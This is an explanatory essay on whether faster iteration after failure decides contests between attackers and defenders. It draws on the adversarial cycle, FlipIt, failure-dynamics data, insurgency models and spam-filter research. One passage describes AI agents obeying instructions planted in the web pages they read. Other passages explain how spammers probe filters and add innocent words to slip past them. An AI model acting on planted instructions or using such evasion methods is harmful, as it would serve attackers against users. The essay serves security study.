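# Does the faster learner win? Iteration speed after failure in contests fought with AI

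## What does it mean to say that iteration speed decides a contest?

A filter blocks a message, the sender rewrites it, and the new version gets through until someone updates the filter. Much of computer security consists of such contests, in which attacker and defender take turns failing and trying again. Both sides now use artificial intelligence for parts of this work, which shortens the time between a failure and the next try. One view is that the side that improves fastest after each failure will win, even against an opponent with a stronger model.

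Facebook's contest with phishers (criminals who trick people into giving up their passwords) helps clarify that claim. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how, some years earlier, phishers were sending Facebook users messages with predictable subject lines, which the company's filters caught easily. The phishers disguised the text, and Facebook then looked at user reports and at the network addresses the messages came from.

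An *attempt* is one try at attacking or defending, such as each message and each filter in that exchange. *Feedback* is whatever the side making the attempt sees of its outcome, which may be nothing. A sender learns at once that the wording failed if the message bounces, but may keep using it for days if the message goes to a spam folder without notice. *Iteration speed* is the number of full rounds of attempt, feedback and revision that a side completes in a given time.

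*Learning per attempt* is how much a side's next attempt improves because of what the last one revealed. It can differ a great deal between two sides with the same iteration speed. If one sender swaps words at random forty times a day, and another sends five messages that each differ in a single respect and so learns what the filter reacts to, the second may well be ahead by evening. A side's rate of improvement is roughly its iteration speed multiplied by its learning per attempt.

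*Capability* is how well a model or team performs on a first attempt, before any feedback from this opponent. *Deployment delay* is the time between having a fix and having it in force everywhere it is needed. This might be minutes for a filter on a company's own servers, but it is much longer for software on other people's machines. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving defenders better access to AI than attackers, puts the wait between a patch's release and its installation at a few days to several months. This delay counts toward the length of a round, so a defender who writes a fix in an hour but needs a month to install it has a month-long round.

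### The adversarial cycle

Stein and colleagues divided the contest into four repeating phases, which they called the adversarial cycle. During Attack, the defender has not noticed the attack, and only the attacker's resources and the site's general rate limits constrain it. During Detect, the defender has noticed and is preparing a response by training a model, extending the list of known bad sources, and uploading both to the machines that do the filtering. Deployment delay falls in this phase. During Defense, the response is in force and the attack no longer works, though the attacker may not know it. During Mutate, the attacker knows and is looking for a way around the response. Once the attacker finds one, the cycle starts again.

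The attacker controls Attack and Detect, and the defender controls Defense and Mutate. That looks odd at first, because the defender is the one hard at work during Detect and the attacker is the one hard at work during Mutate. But control here is about what happens in the meantime. Bad messages flow while the defender builds a response, and they stop while the attacker looks for a way around it. Each side's slowness is the other side's time in control. If the defender's response time is Attack plus Detect, and the attacker's response time is Defense plus Mutate, then:

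attacker's share of time in control = defender's response time ÷ (defender's response time + attacker's response time)

A side can therefore gain by speeding itself up or by slowing its opponent down. Facebook did both. To slow phishers down, it hid suspected phishers' messages from everyone else but let the senders still see them, which lengthened the Defense phase. It also favoured signals that are harder for attackers to change, preferring network addresses to wording, for example, which lengthened the Mutate phase.

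Zeltser, in *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses*, a practitioner's note on the model, pointed out that either side can gain by automating its own part of the work. AI is one way to do this. Suppose, for illustration, that Attack lasts 8 hours, Detect 4, Defense 24 and Mutate 72. The attacker is in control during Attack and Detect, which take up 12 of the 108 hours, or 11%. If the attacker then gets an AI system that notices a block within an hour and finds a way around it within another, the attacker's share rises to 12 hours out of 14, or 86%, even though the attacker's messages are no more persuasive than before. If the defender then uses AI to cut Attack and Detect to 2 hours together, the share falls to 2 hours out of 4, or 50%.

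| Illustrative case | Attack + Detect | Defense + Mutate | Full cycle | Attacker in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 12 h | 96 h | 108 h | 11% |
| Attacker speeds up | 12 h | 2 h | 14 h | 86% |
| Both speed up | 2 h | 2 h | 4 h | 50% |
| Every phase six times faster than at the start | 2 h | 16 h | 18 h | 11% |

The right-hand column depends only on relative speed, so speeding up every phase equally doesn't change it. In the "both speed up" case, the defender becomes six times faster but is still far worse off than at the start, because the attacker becomes 48 times faster. To return to 11% against an attacker who needs two hours, the defender would have to detect and respond within 15 minutes.

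Damage isn't always proportional to time in control, though, because stolen accounts help to steal more accounts. Stein and colleagues warned that attacks on a social network can grow exponentially while the attacker is in control. Suppose each round starts from one stolen account and the number doubles every two hours. A 12-hour window then yields 63 further accounts, and a two-hour window yields one. Over 108 hours, users lose 63 accounts at the starting speeds, about 490 if only the attacker speeds up, and 27 if both sides do. In that last case the attacker is in control half the time instead of a ninth of it, yet steals less than half as many accounts as at the starting speeds. If every phase is six times faster than at the start, the attacker's share of time is still a ninth, but the loss falls to 6. So the rule that only relative speed matters holds for time in control. It holds for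 damage only if damage builds up at a steady rate, which it doesn't when an attack spreads from victim to victim.

This is also why the Facebook engineers sometimes preferred a less accurate filter sooner to a more accurate one later. They would rather have a 2% false-alarm rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, than a 1% rate tomorrow, when the same attack would affect 100,000. This was their judgement from running a very large system, not an experimental result.

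### Boyd's loop

The idea is older than social networks. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, spent his retirement working out a general theory of conflict. Boyd (2018), *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, a set of briefing slides published as a book two decades after his death, describes fighting as a loop of observation, orientation, decision and action (OODA). Boyd argued that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's loop. One of his charts, reproduced on Slightly East of New (2010), a website about his ideas, includes the line "He who can handle the quickest rate of change survives." He advised compressing one's own time and stretching out the adversary's, the same two methods that the Facebook engineers later described.

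Boyd's examples were the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in Korea, the German defeat of France in 1940, and the Israeli raid on Entebbe in 1976. He picked these victories after the event, and nobody held the quality of the pilots or troops fixed, so they illustrate the idea without testing it. The analogy with software is also incomplete, because Boyd wanted a fast tempo to throw the enemy into confusion and disorder, and a spam filter doesn't react that way. Mostly the arithmetic of response times carries over to software.

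Boyd also meant more than raw speed. In the final version of his loop, a decision is a hypothesis, an action tests it, and the results feed back into orientation, the stage at which a side makes sense of what it has observed. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness* describes a contest in which side B has inherently faster loops but still loses the initiative, because it moves quickly in the wrong direction, to the advantage of a better-oriented side A. B has iteration speed but lacks learning per attempt.

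Recent statements about AI are blunter. The US Department of War (2026) told its commanders in its January AI strategy that "speed wins", that they must "weaponize learning speed", and that they should manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". An opinion writer in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, calls learning speed "learning velocity" and attributes the edge of criminals and hostile intelligence services to faster learning, not necessarily to better technology or greater resources. The article offers no measurements, and its proposed law of learning velocity, modelled on Moore's law for computer chips, gives the doubling time only as "X".

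### Three rival answers

If speed decides, the side that completes more useful rounds in the same time wins, no matter how poor its first attempt was. If capability decides, the side with the stronger model or team wins, because it needs few rounds or none. If structure decides, the winner depends on the terms of the contest: who moves last, how damaging a failure is, and whether anyone can remove the weakness.

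People who have to act on these views tend to mix them. *Asymmetry by Design* turns the capability answer into a policy by proposing to get powerful AI to defenders while keeping it from attackers. But it calls the near-term question "one of speed", because attackers will run through their loops faster than software makers can get patches onto users' machines. The Department of War declares that speed wins, but it also demands the newest commercial models within 30 days of their release. Wanting both is sensible for anyone with something to defend, but it doesn't help tell the two apart.

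The structural answer starts from the different tasks the two sides face. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, asked who will win if both sides use AI agents, meaning systems that plan and act over many steps with little supervision. They answered that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender must succeed continuously and keep the system usable, legal and affordable. They regard the cycle of detection, evasion and retraining as a structural property of any defence that learns, and expect the race to continue with no final victory.

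The structure of a contest can also affect how fast each side moves. According to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), AI can speed up an attacker's reconnaissance and search for vulnerabilities, but a defender's work of validating alerts, coordinating teams and deploying patches is harder to speed up because rushing it can break things. If that is right, a defender may be slower for reasons that a faster model would not fix. Defenders also have some advantages. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attackers choose the target and the moment, but that attacks take time, attackers must get through every layer of defence, and defenders outnumber them.

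Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier take the structural argument furthest in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, 2025). An AI agent that reads web pages takes in text that an attacker may have written, and current language models have no built-in way to mark which text has authority and which is only data. If the text contains a planted instruction, a faster agent would follow it sooner. Raghavan and Schneier write that the speed of the agent's loop is "irrelevant" when the adversary controls its sensors and actuators.

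### What "decisive" would require

Iteration speed could help a side without deciding the contest. To call it decisive, one would have to show that changing the two sides' relative speed while holding capability fixed changes who wins, and does so more reliably than changing capability while holding relative speed fixed.

An experiment on the spam contest could give the sender one language model and compare revising the message every three days with revising it every hour, to see whether the winner changes. It could then keep the interval fixed and swap in a stronger model. Speed looks decisive if a weak model revising hourly regularly gets past a filter that stops a strong model revising every three days, and if the same holds for very different kinds of filters. If neither change affects the outcome, the structure of the contest probably decides it.

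Such a test is hard to run fairly, partly because speed and capability are hard to separate. A stronger model may also diagnose its failures better and so need fewer rounds. Going from one revision every three days to one every hour is a 72-fold speed-up, and comparing that with a slightly better model would be lopsided. Spending the same money on each would be fairer. The test also has to define "winning", which depends on the contestant. An attacker who wants one administrator's password cares about a single success. A spammer cares more about the *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that achieve their aim, and about how many attempts the budget allows. A platform might count hours of attacker control or accounts lost, which moved in opposite directions in the worked example.

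Evidence from real incidents rarely fits the test. The National Academies found no widely accepted framework for evaluating the cyber capabilities of AI. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) found no common measure of offensive and defensive tempo, and no way yet to tell how the gap between them changes as models get stronger. For example, the AI company Hugging Face reported that language models had cut the reconstruction of an incident from days to hours, but there was no comparable human-paced baseline for that figure. Judging whether a defender's time saving supports or undermines the speed view also requires knowing how fast the attacker was moving and how good each side's model was to begin with.

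## Why might a fast learner beat a stronger opponent?

Real incidents seldom reveal how fast each side was moving. A mathematical model can set both speeds exactly and keep everything else equal, so it is useful for studying how much speed helps before either side learns anything. Van Dijk, Juels and colleagues introduced the simplest such model, a two-player game, in *FlipIt* (2013) to understand intruders who take over a system completely and go unnoticed for long periods.

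### Speed without learning

In the game FlipIt, an attacker and a defender compete for control of one resource, such as a password, a server or a secret key. Either player can take control immediately by making a move. With a password, the attacker's move is to steal it and the defender's is to reset it. Each player tries to get the highest score they can, gaining points for time in control and losing points for each move. Neither can see the other's moves, so the only way to find out who is in control is to move, and a player who was already in control loses those points for nothing.

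Suppose both players press at regular intervals, each starting at a random moment, and let r be the slower player's rate divided by the faster player's. Between two consecutive presses by the faster player, the slower player presses at most once, with probability r. That press is equally likely to come at any point in the gap, so after such a press the slower player holds the resource for half the gap on average. The slower player therefore holds the resource for r/2 of the time, and the faster player for 1 − r/2.

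If r = 1, each side is in control half the time. If the defender resets the password every week and the attacker steals it every four weeks, r = 1/4 and the defender is in control 87.5% of the time. Doubling the defender's speed would raise that only to about 94%, and each further gain in speed would add less. As in the adversarial cycle, time in control depends only on relative speed, so if both players double their pace, they split the time as before but double their costs.

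Costs also determine which player is faster. Van Dijk and colleagues worked out the pair of speeds at which neither player could gain by changing pace. At those speeds, the player with the lower cost per press presses more often, and the ratio of speeds is the inverse of the ratio of costs. If a press costs the attacker 1.5 times as much as the defender, the defender presses 1.5 times as often and holds the resource two-thirds of the time. The attacker holds it for the remaining third but spends all of that gain on presses. Anything that lowers the cost of a press for one side only, as AI might, would therefore make that side faster.

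A fast enough defender can even end the contest. Suppose that stealing the password costs the attacker as much as ten days of control are worth, and the defender resets it every two weeks. A thief who doesn't know the schedule gets an average of seven days of control from each theft, which is worth less than the theft costs, so he does better not to attack. The same is true for any interval below 20 days. The defender still has to pay for the resets, so van Dijk and colleagues recommended designing systems in which defensive moves are very cheap. Their example was running servers as virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can easily rebuild from a clean copy.

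### Learning when to move

This assumes that the attacker doesn't know when the defender will move. Suppose instead that the attacker learns when the last reset happened, for instance because a stolen password stops working. If the resets are regular, the attacker soon knows the whole schedule and can steal the password again right after each one. Both players still move equally often, but the attacker now has a working password nearly all the time instead of half the time.

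Learning the reset schedule also helps a slower attacker. An attacker who steals the password right after every fourth reset holds it for the full gap between resets rather than half of it, or 25% of the time rather than 12.5%. Knowing the schedule therefore doubles the value of an attempt in this game. It also makes the attacker harder to drive out. In the example above, the defender would have to reset the password more often than every ten days, rather than every 20.

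A program can acquire this knowledge by itself. In *QFlip*, Oakley and Oprea (2019) built a FlipIt player that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn rewards. They proved results about its convergence against an opponent who moves at regular intervals, and in their experiments it reached the best possible strategy.

How much an attacker learns from each attempt depends partly on the defender. The defender can leave nothing to learn by resetting the password at random moments, so that the time since the last reset gives no information about when the next will come. The attacker's best strategy is then to attack at regular intervals, as an attacker who had learned nothing would. If both sides move equally often on average, the defender holds the password about 37% of the time. A regular reset schedule would give the defender 50% against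 an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, but almost nothing against one who has worked it out.

No player in FlipIt is stronger than another, because every press works no matter who makes it. The game can therefore show that speed helps between equals, but not that it beats strength. Van Dijk and colleagues sketched a variant in which strength matters. The attacker could use either a published attack or a "zero-day", which exploits a flaw that has no patch yet and takes more resources. The defender could either patch a machine or use more resources to reinstall its software. Patching would not win back a machine taken with a zero-day, so a defender who only patched, even every minute, would lose permanently to an attacker who used one zero-day.

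### Learning from one's own failures

A faster learner can beat a stronger opponent only if its later attempts are better than its earlier ones. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied when that happens in *Quantifying the dynamics of failure across science, startups and security*. They found that people's last failure before a success was better than their first, but that runs of failure were longer than luck alone would produce. Neither of the two familiar explanations for success after repeated failure fits these data. If people succeeded just by persisting, with the same chance each time, their attempts wouldn't improve. Learning that makes each attempt better than the last should keep runs of failure short.

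Their own model combines the two. It works as follows:

1. An attempt consists of many independent components. For a grant proposal these might be the budget, the preliminary data and the plan for managing data. Each component has a score between 0 and 1.
2. Before a new attempt, the person looks at each component and finds the best version among the last k attempts. Its score is x*.
3. With probability (1 − x*)^α, the person makes a new version. This takes one unit of time, and the new score is a random number between 0 and 1, so it may well be worse.
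4. Otherwise the person reuses the best version, which takes no time and keeps its score.

The number k represents memory, and α represents how readily someone leaves good work alone. When α = 0.6, a person remakes a component scoring 0.5 about 66% of the time, one scoring 0.9 about 25% of the time, and one scoring 0.99 about 6% of the time.

Progress depends on whether memory exceeds a threshold, k* = 1/α, rather than rising gradually with memory. People below the threshold stagnate, meaning that their attempts stop getting better or quicker after the first few, while people above it keep improving in both respects.

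The component that scores 0.99 helps explain why. Someone with k = 1 remembers only the last attempt. They have about a 1 in 16 chance of remaking the component on the next attempt, which would almost certainly make it worse and lose the good version. Someone with k = 3 loses the good version only by remaking the component three times in a row, which has about a 1 in 4,000 chance of happening. Each attempt has about a 1 in 1,600 chance of producing an even better version. So a person with k = 1 will probably lose a very good component long before improving on it, while a person with k = 3 will probably improve on it first. More generally, a version with score x survives for about 1/(1 − x)^(kα) attempts. The average of this over all possible scores is finite when kα is below 1, and good versions then always disappear too soon for progress to build up, but it is infinite when kα is above 1,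 because the best versions last almost forever.

With α = 0.6 the threshold is 1.67, so a person who remembers only one past attempt (k = 1) stagnates, while a person who remembers two or more gets faster. For the second person, the time per attempt falls in proportion to n^−γ, where n is the number of the attempt. Yin, Wang and colleagues derived the exponent γ in *Supplementary Information for Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security*. It is 1/6 for k = 2 and 0.375 for every k of 3 or more. If the rule holds from the first attempt, the tenth takes 68% as long as the first when k = 2, and 42% as long when k is at least 3. Remembering more than three attempts does not increase the rate of progress.

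This can let a fast learner overtake a stronger opponent. For k of at least 3 and α = 0.6, an attempt's average shortfall from a perfect score also shrinks as n^−0.375. Suppose, going a little beyond the model, that a weak side starts with a shortfall of 0.8 and a strong side has stopped improving at 0.4. The weak side pulls ahead at its seventh attempt. If the strong side's shortfall is 0.2, the weak side pulls ahead at its 41st attempt, but because later attempts are quicker, all 41 take only about 15 times as long as the first.

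If both sides learn at the same rate per attempt, the weak side has to make more attempts than the strong side to match it. If its shortfall is twice as large as the strong side's, it needs more than six times as many attempts, and if it is four times as large, about 40 times as many. So a speed advantage can make up for a modest gap in capability with a manageable number of extra attempts, but a wide gap requires far more. These numbers depend on the choice of α, which no one has measured for attackers and defenders.

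### What the records of failure show

Yin and colleagues tested the model on three large sets of records, covering applications for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), start-ups with venture capital, and terrorist attacks. They compared people or groups who eventually succeeded with those who failed and then made no further attempt for at least five years.

| | Grants, 1985–2015 | Start-ups, 1970–2016 | Terrorist attacks, 1970–2017 |
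| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records | 776,721 applications by 139,091 scientists | 58,111 companies and 253,579 innovators | 170,350 attacks by 3,178 organisations |
| Success | Funding | Stock-market listing or high-value sale or merger | At least one death |
| Exponent γ for eventual winners | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Range of attempts behind it | Up to 10 | Up to 7 | Up to 4 |
| Gap at the end of that range, as a share of the first | 44% | 37% | 41% |

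The last row follows from the fitted exponents and describes only eventual winners. Among eventual losers, the gaps between failures showed no significant trend after the second.

The winners and losers had failed about equally often before their final attempt, so the winners had not simply been more persistent. Their first attempts were of similar quality, as measured by reviewers' scores for grants, the size of the first investment for start-ups and the number of people wounded for attacks. Only the winners had improved by the second attempt, though the differences between the groups were modest at that stage. The comparison of first attempts covered only those who went on to fail several times, including just 145 unsuccessful grant applicants, so it could have missed a small difference in initial talent.

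In the grant data, a simple statistical model used the timing of the first three failures to predict who would eventually succeed. Given one future winner and one future loser, it could tell which was which about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For grants and start-ups, the gaps between failures already differed between winners and losers at the second failure. The evidence for this early difference was weak for terrorist groups, and their exponent was estimated from no more than four attempts per group.

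There is also some direct evidence that winners save time by reusing work. For grant applications submitted after 2008, Yin and colleagues used software to assign standard medical subject terms to each abstract, then counted how many of an applicant's terms were new. Among applicants who eventually succeeded, the number of new terms per proposal shrank at about the same rate as the time between proposals. The losers' abstracts didn't go back far enough for the same check. In the model, at least, people who stagnate do more work than people who progress, because they keep replacing parts that were already good.

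### Is speed the cause?

In the model, people choose whether to keep or remake each component, and those choices determine how long each attempt takes. Someone above the threshold speeds up because they have less and less to remake. Their speed comes from learning, so these results don't prove that faster iteration leads to success.

If a manager forces a stagnating team with k = 1 to submit twice as often, the team gets twice as many chances to succeed, but its attempts will be no better in the long run. The extra chances may be worth having if a single success is enough, as it often is for an attacker, but a defender that has to succeed every day can't rely on occasional luck. To improve, the team would need to keep better records of what worked. It might then speed up, but only as a result. The predictive power of early timing doesn't show that speed causes success, since a symptom can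 predict an outcome without causing it.

The grant and start-up data have another limitation for this question, which is that nobody studies an applicant's last failure in order to make the next one more likely. A review panel doesn't redesign its criteria to defeat an applicant who came close last time. Applicants do compete with each other, and a proposal of unchanged quality can slip down the rankings as rivals improve, but those rivals aren't working to defeat that applicant in particular. Counter-terrorism forces do study their opponents, but Yin and colleagues left competition out of the model.

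Yin and colleagues did mention one way an opponent could enter the model. Past versions can be forgotten, but they can also become useless when the world changes. Terrorist tactics, for example, lose value when earlier attacks lead to tighter security. An opponent who changes the defences often enough could therefore lower the attacker's effective k. With α = 0.6, a defender who made every lesson obsolete after one further attempt would push the attacker from progress into stagnation, however good the attacker's notes were. Speed would then be a cause, but by a different route, because the defender's fast changes would damage the attacker's learning. This extends the model beyond anything Yin and colleagues tested.

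### An opponent who adapts

In *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011) asked how insurgents in Afghanistan had increased the frequency of fatal attacks against a far stronger military coalition. Their answer was that the insurgents adapted faster.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen's Red Queen hypothesis takes its name from a character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running just to stay in the same place. As Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues explain in *Running with the Red Queen* (2014), the hypothesis holds that whenever one species adapts, others counter the adaptation, so all of them must keep evolving and none gains a lasting advantage on average. The race can end if the species settle into a balance or if one falls so far behind that it dies out.

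Johnson and colleagues cast the insurgents as the Red Queen and the coalition as a slower "Blue King", and let the Queen get ahead. They counted fatal days, meaning days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. They then fitted a *progress curve*, a power law in which the time between successive events shrinks as experience grows:

τ_n = τ_1 n^−b

Here τ_1 is the time between the first two fatal days, τ_n is the nth such gap, and b measures how quickly the gaps shrink. Researchers had long used similar curves for factory output and surgical teams.

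To explain the curve, Johnson and colleagues assumed that the insurgents have a lead, which rises when they find a new advantage and falls when the military counters it. The larger the lead, the more often fatal days occur. If the lead grows as n^b, the gaps between fatal days shrink as n^−b, so the exponent indicates how well the military is keeping up.

| b | What happens to the insurgents' lead | Tenth gap if the first is 100 days |
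| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The military cancels each advance, and the lead stays near zero | 100 days |
| 0.5 | Gains and losses are equally likely, like tosses of a coin | 32 days |
| 1 | The military doesn't counter the advances, and the lead grows at every step | 10 days |

In the middle case, one side can build a lead by chance even though neither has an advantage, as with tosses of a fair coin. The average result of many tosses is zero, but the typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Some provinces therefore drift in the insurgents' favour and others in the military's. An exponent above 1 would mean that the insurgents' lead is accelerating, and one below 0 would mean that fatal days are becoming rarer.

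The data came from iCasualties, a website that records military deaths, and covered Afghanistan from 2001 and Iraq from 2003, both until the summer of 2010. The exponents for individual provinces scattered widely around 0.5. Only about half the provinces had enough fatal days to fit a curve. This fits the coin-toss picture, in which the military should be ahead in about half of them. But a province might also be quiet because it contained few insurgents or few soldiers. And because the quiet provinces were left out, the curves describe places where the insurgents were already doing well.

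In Iraq, the gaps between fatal days had been shrinking, but they generally grew around the time of the "surge", when the United States sent more troops. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that this happened while the number of targets rose, so the earlier acceleration was not just the result of having more soldiers to attack. The reversal fits the idea that a defender who adapts fast enough can take back the lead, but it doesn't isolate the effect of speed because the coalition also became larger.

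They also found that provinces with a long first gap tended to have a high b. In Afghanistan the relation was close to a straight line, b = 0.91 log₁₀ τ_1 − 1.25, and they used it to make rough predictions of later fatal days from the first gap alone, sometimes years ahead. They suggested that insurgents in different provinces faced a common enemy and copied each other's successful tactics. Part of the relation may have a simpler explanation. The line implies that the fitted curves all pass close to one point, a gap of about 24 days near the 13th fatal day. If provinces simply had similar gaps in the middle of the conflict, then the longer a province's first gap happened to be, the steeper its curve would have to be to reach that level. That would produce much the same line without any copying.

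The biggest weakness is that nobody measured the lead directly. Johnson and colleagues inferred it from the frequency of attacks and then used it to explain that same frequency. They had no separate record of how quickly the insurgents changed tactics or the military responded.

### Faster, or just bigger?

A simpler reason attacks might come more often is that there are more attackers. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* (Clauset and Gleditsch, 2012) compares a terrorist organisation to a factory that adds production lines. A group begins as a single cell. Its first attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan their own attacks. If each cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, an organisation with one cell attacks every 100 days and an organisation with ten cells attacks every ten days on average, even though no cell has become quicker or better.

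If every attack brings in about the same number of recruits, the organisation's size grows in proportion to k, which here is the number of attacks, not Yin's memory. The gap between attacks is inversely proportional to size, so this mechanism predicts that the gap shrinks as 1/k, a progress curve with an exponent of 1. Clauset and Gleditsch simulated 10,000 organisations with these rules and obtained that curve whether recruitment was fast or slow.

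They then examined 10,335 attacks by 910 organisations worldwide between 1968 and 2008. The estimated exponent was 1.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.1. It varied with ideology, from 0.9 for nationalist and separatist groups to 1.7 for religious groups, though the religious estimate had an uncertainty of 0.5. A handful of reactionary groups hardly accelerated at all.

The sizes of the organisations provided a more direct test. Experts had estimated the peak size of 381 groups to the nearest order of magnitude, and 80 of these had carried out at least two deadly attacks between 1998 and 2005. Among those 80, larger groups had shorter gaps between attacks and more attacks in total. A model using the groups' attack patterns put 59% of them in the right size category, compared with 44% for always guessing the most common one. This is moderate support for the theory, since the sample is small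 and the measurements are crude. The results also can't show whether growth or frequent attacks came first, because under the theory each leads to the other.

The average number of deaths in a deadly attack was about the same for new groups as for very experienced ones, and large groups were more lethal overall only because they attacked more often. The groups may still have been learning to attack more effectively, as in the original Red Queen idea, where both sides improve and neither gains an advantage. Governments were improving their security over the same period, so a group that learned just enough to keep up would show no increase in deaths per deadly attack.

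Clauset and Gleditsch concluded that learning plays a lesser role in the acceleration than growth does. They argued that if a fixed number of members were also becoming more efficient, the exponent should be above 1. That argument assumes steady recruitment. If later attacks brought in fewer recruits than earlier ones, growth alone would give an exponent below 1, and learning could make up the difference. So an exponent of 1 is consistent with growth alone, but it doesn't rule out a mixture of growth and learning.

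They also replied directly to the Red Queen account, writing that its abstract race is hard to check because nothing specifies how real events and structures determine who is ahead. The number of fighters can be counted, at least in principle. On this view, the frequency of attacks in an Afghan province mainly reflected how many insurgents were active there. Johnson and colleagues' lower exponents, around 0.5, would then suggest that fatal attacks added fewer and fewer fighters, or that the military was removing some of them. Both accounts can accommodate the longer gaps in Iraq after the surge. Under the Red Queen account, the military adapted faster, and under the other, the insurgency shrank.

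Growth explains the grant data poorly, because each series of applications belongs to a single scientist and the proposals got better as well as quicker. It also doesn't easily explain one part of the terrorism data. Yin and colleagues found that the groups that went on to kill someone wounded more people in their second failed attack than in their first, while the other groups showed no improvement. This finding and Clauset and Gleditsch's may both be right, because Yin and colleagues studied groups' early failures, while Clauset and Gleditsch studied later, deadly attacks. A new group may have a lot to learn from its first few failures, and an established one may gain more from recruits.

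This is awkward for the claim that the faster learner wins, because the best evidence that learning produces speed comes from grant applications, where no opponent was trying to prevent it. In armed conflict, where an opponent was, a growing number of attackers explains the acceleration at least as well as learning does.

AI makes it more important to distinguish how often an attacker tries from how much it learns each time. Clauset and Gleditsch assumed that people have to conceive and plan each attack, and they expected even cyber-terrorism to be hard to scale up without advances in general artificial intelligence. AI agents can now do part of that work, and an attacker can add agents without recruiting anyone. A hundred copies of one agent could make attempts a hundred times as often while every copy repeats the same mistakes. The defender would see a sudden increase in speed, even though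 the attacker was learning nothing. To detect learning, a defender would have to look beyond the number of attacks per day and check whether later attempts get further than earlier ones against the same defences, and whether the other copies use what one copy learns.

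## How did spam filters and online platforms cope with attackers who learn?

The grant data had no opponent trying to defeat the learner, and the insurgency data lacked a direct measure of learning. Email spam is easier to study because researchers can replay both sides' moves on real messages and count how many get through.

### Words against words

The earliest spam filters relied on lists of suspicious words and known senders. Spammers got round the word lists by misspelling, for example by writing "vi@gra" for "Viagra". From 1998 researchers turned to statistical filters, which learn from examples of spam and legitimate mail instead of following fixed rules. The most popular kind, naive Bayes, gives each word a weight:

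weight = ln (share of spam containing the word ÷ share of legitimate mail containing the word)

The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks it if the total passes a threshold. A word found in 2% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail has a weight of 3.0. Misspelling a word helps spammers only until the filter retrains on messages containing the new spelling. "Vi@gra" then gets a high weight of its own, because honest senders hardly ever use it.

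But spammers could exploit the sum by padding their messages with innocent words, and by 2004 they were doing so. A word found in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail has a weight of −1.6, so two such words outweigh the suspicious one.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) was the first paper to treat filtering as a game against a sender who adapts. The sender loses points for every change to a message and gains points when spam gets through. In one version, each added word took away 1 point and each success earned 20, so the sender would add up to 20 words. The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the sender added words and all 481 afterwards.

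Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the padding. For each incoming message, it works out which spam messages a sender who keeps changes to a minimum would have turned into this one, and counts the probabilities of those originals toward blocking it. This filter missed only 93 of the padded messages and blocked no legitimate mail. When the sender swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 messages and the new filter missed 164.

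So a defender who can predict the attacker's next move can counter it without losing a round first. Prediction was unusually easy here because each side knew the other's costs and the sender knew exactly how the original filter worked. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly.

When Dalvi and colleagues let the spammer and the filter keep adapting to each other, the contest never reached a stable state. The spammer used the words that looked most innocent, and the filter came to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and after a while they looked innocent again. A filter that anticipated the spammer's changes beat an ordinary one in every round, but its score kept swinging between two values.

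### What a spammer gains by testing

In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how well a spammer could do without knowing the filter's weights. They used half a million messages that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They compared naive Bayes with a "maximum entropy" filter, which sets all its weights together to classify messages as accurately as possible. The simulated spammer either used public collections of text to guess which words looked innocent, or sent test messages and noted which got through.

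| How the spammer chose words | Test messages (naive Bayes / maximum entropy) | Words needed against naive Bayes | Words needed against maximum entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best guess | 0 / 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Quick search | 3,083 / 4,262 | 59 | 20 |
| Thorough search | 61,982 / 68,987 | 29 | 9 |

The last two columns give the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam through. Feedback clearly helped, but with diminishing returns. Against naive Bayes, the thorough search needed half as many words as the quick one but used 20 times as many tests. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 tests reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, while even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

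Spammers who added random dictionary words to a message made it look more like spam, because so much spam already contained them. To choose words that worked, they had to know what legitimate mail looks like. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a proposed defence that would make such words harder to guess, by treating common words as neutral and relying on words that an outsider is unlikely to associate with the recipient.

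The comparison between the two filters counts against the view that capability decides. On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same rate of false alarms. Yet it was far easier to beat once the spammer had tested it, because it gave very large weights to a few words, and the spammer could find those words. When Lowd and Meek trained it to use smaller weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words to beat it, but still fewer than against naive Bayes.

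Lowd and Meek found only frequent retraining effective as a defence. By adding words found through testing, the spammer cut the amount of spam the original filters blocked by 63% to 99.9%. Lowd and Meek then retrained the filters on 5,000 newer messages in which the spam contained the added words, giving these messages extra weight. Depending on the attack, the retrained filters blocked between 0.15% less and 1.4% more spam than the originals had before it began.

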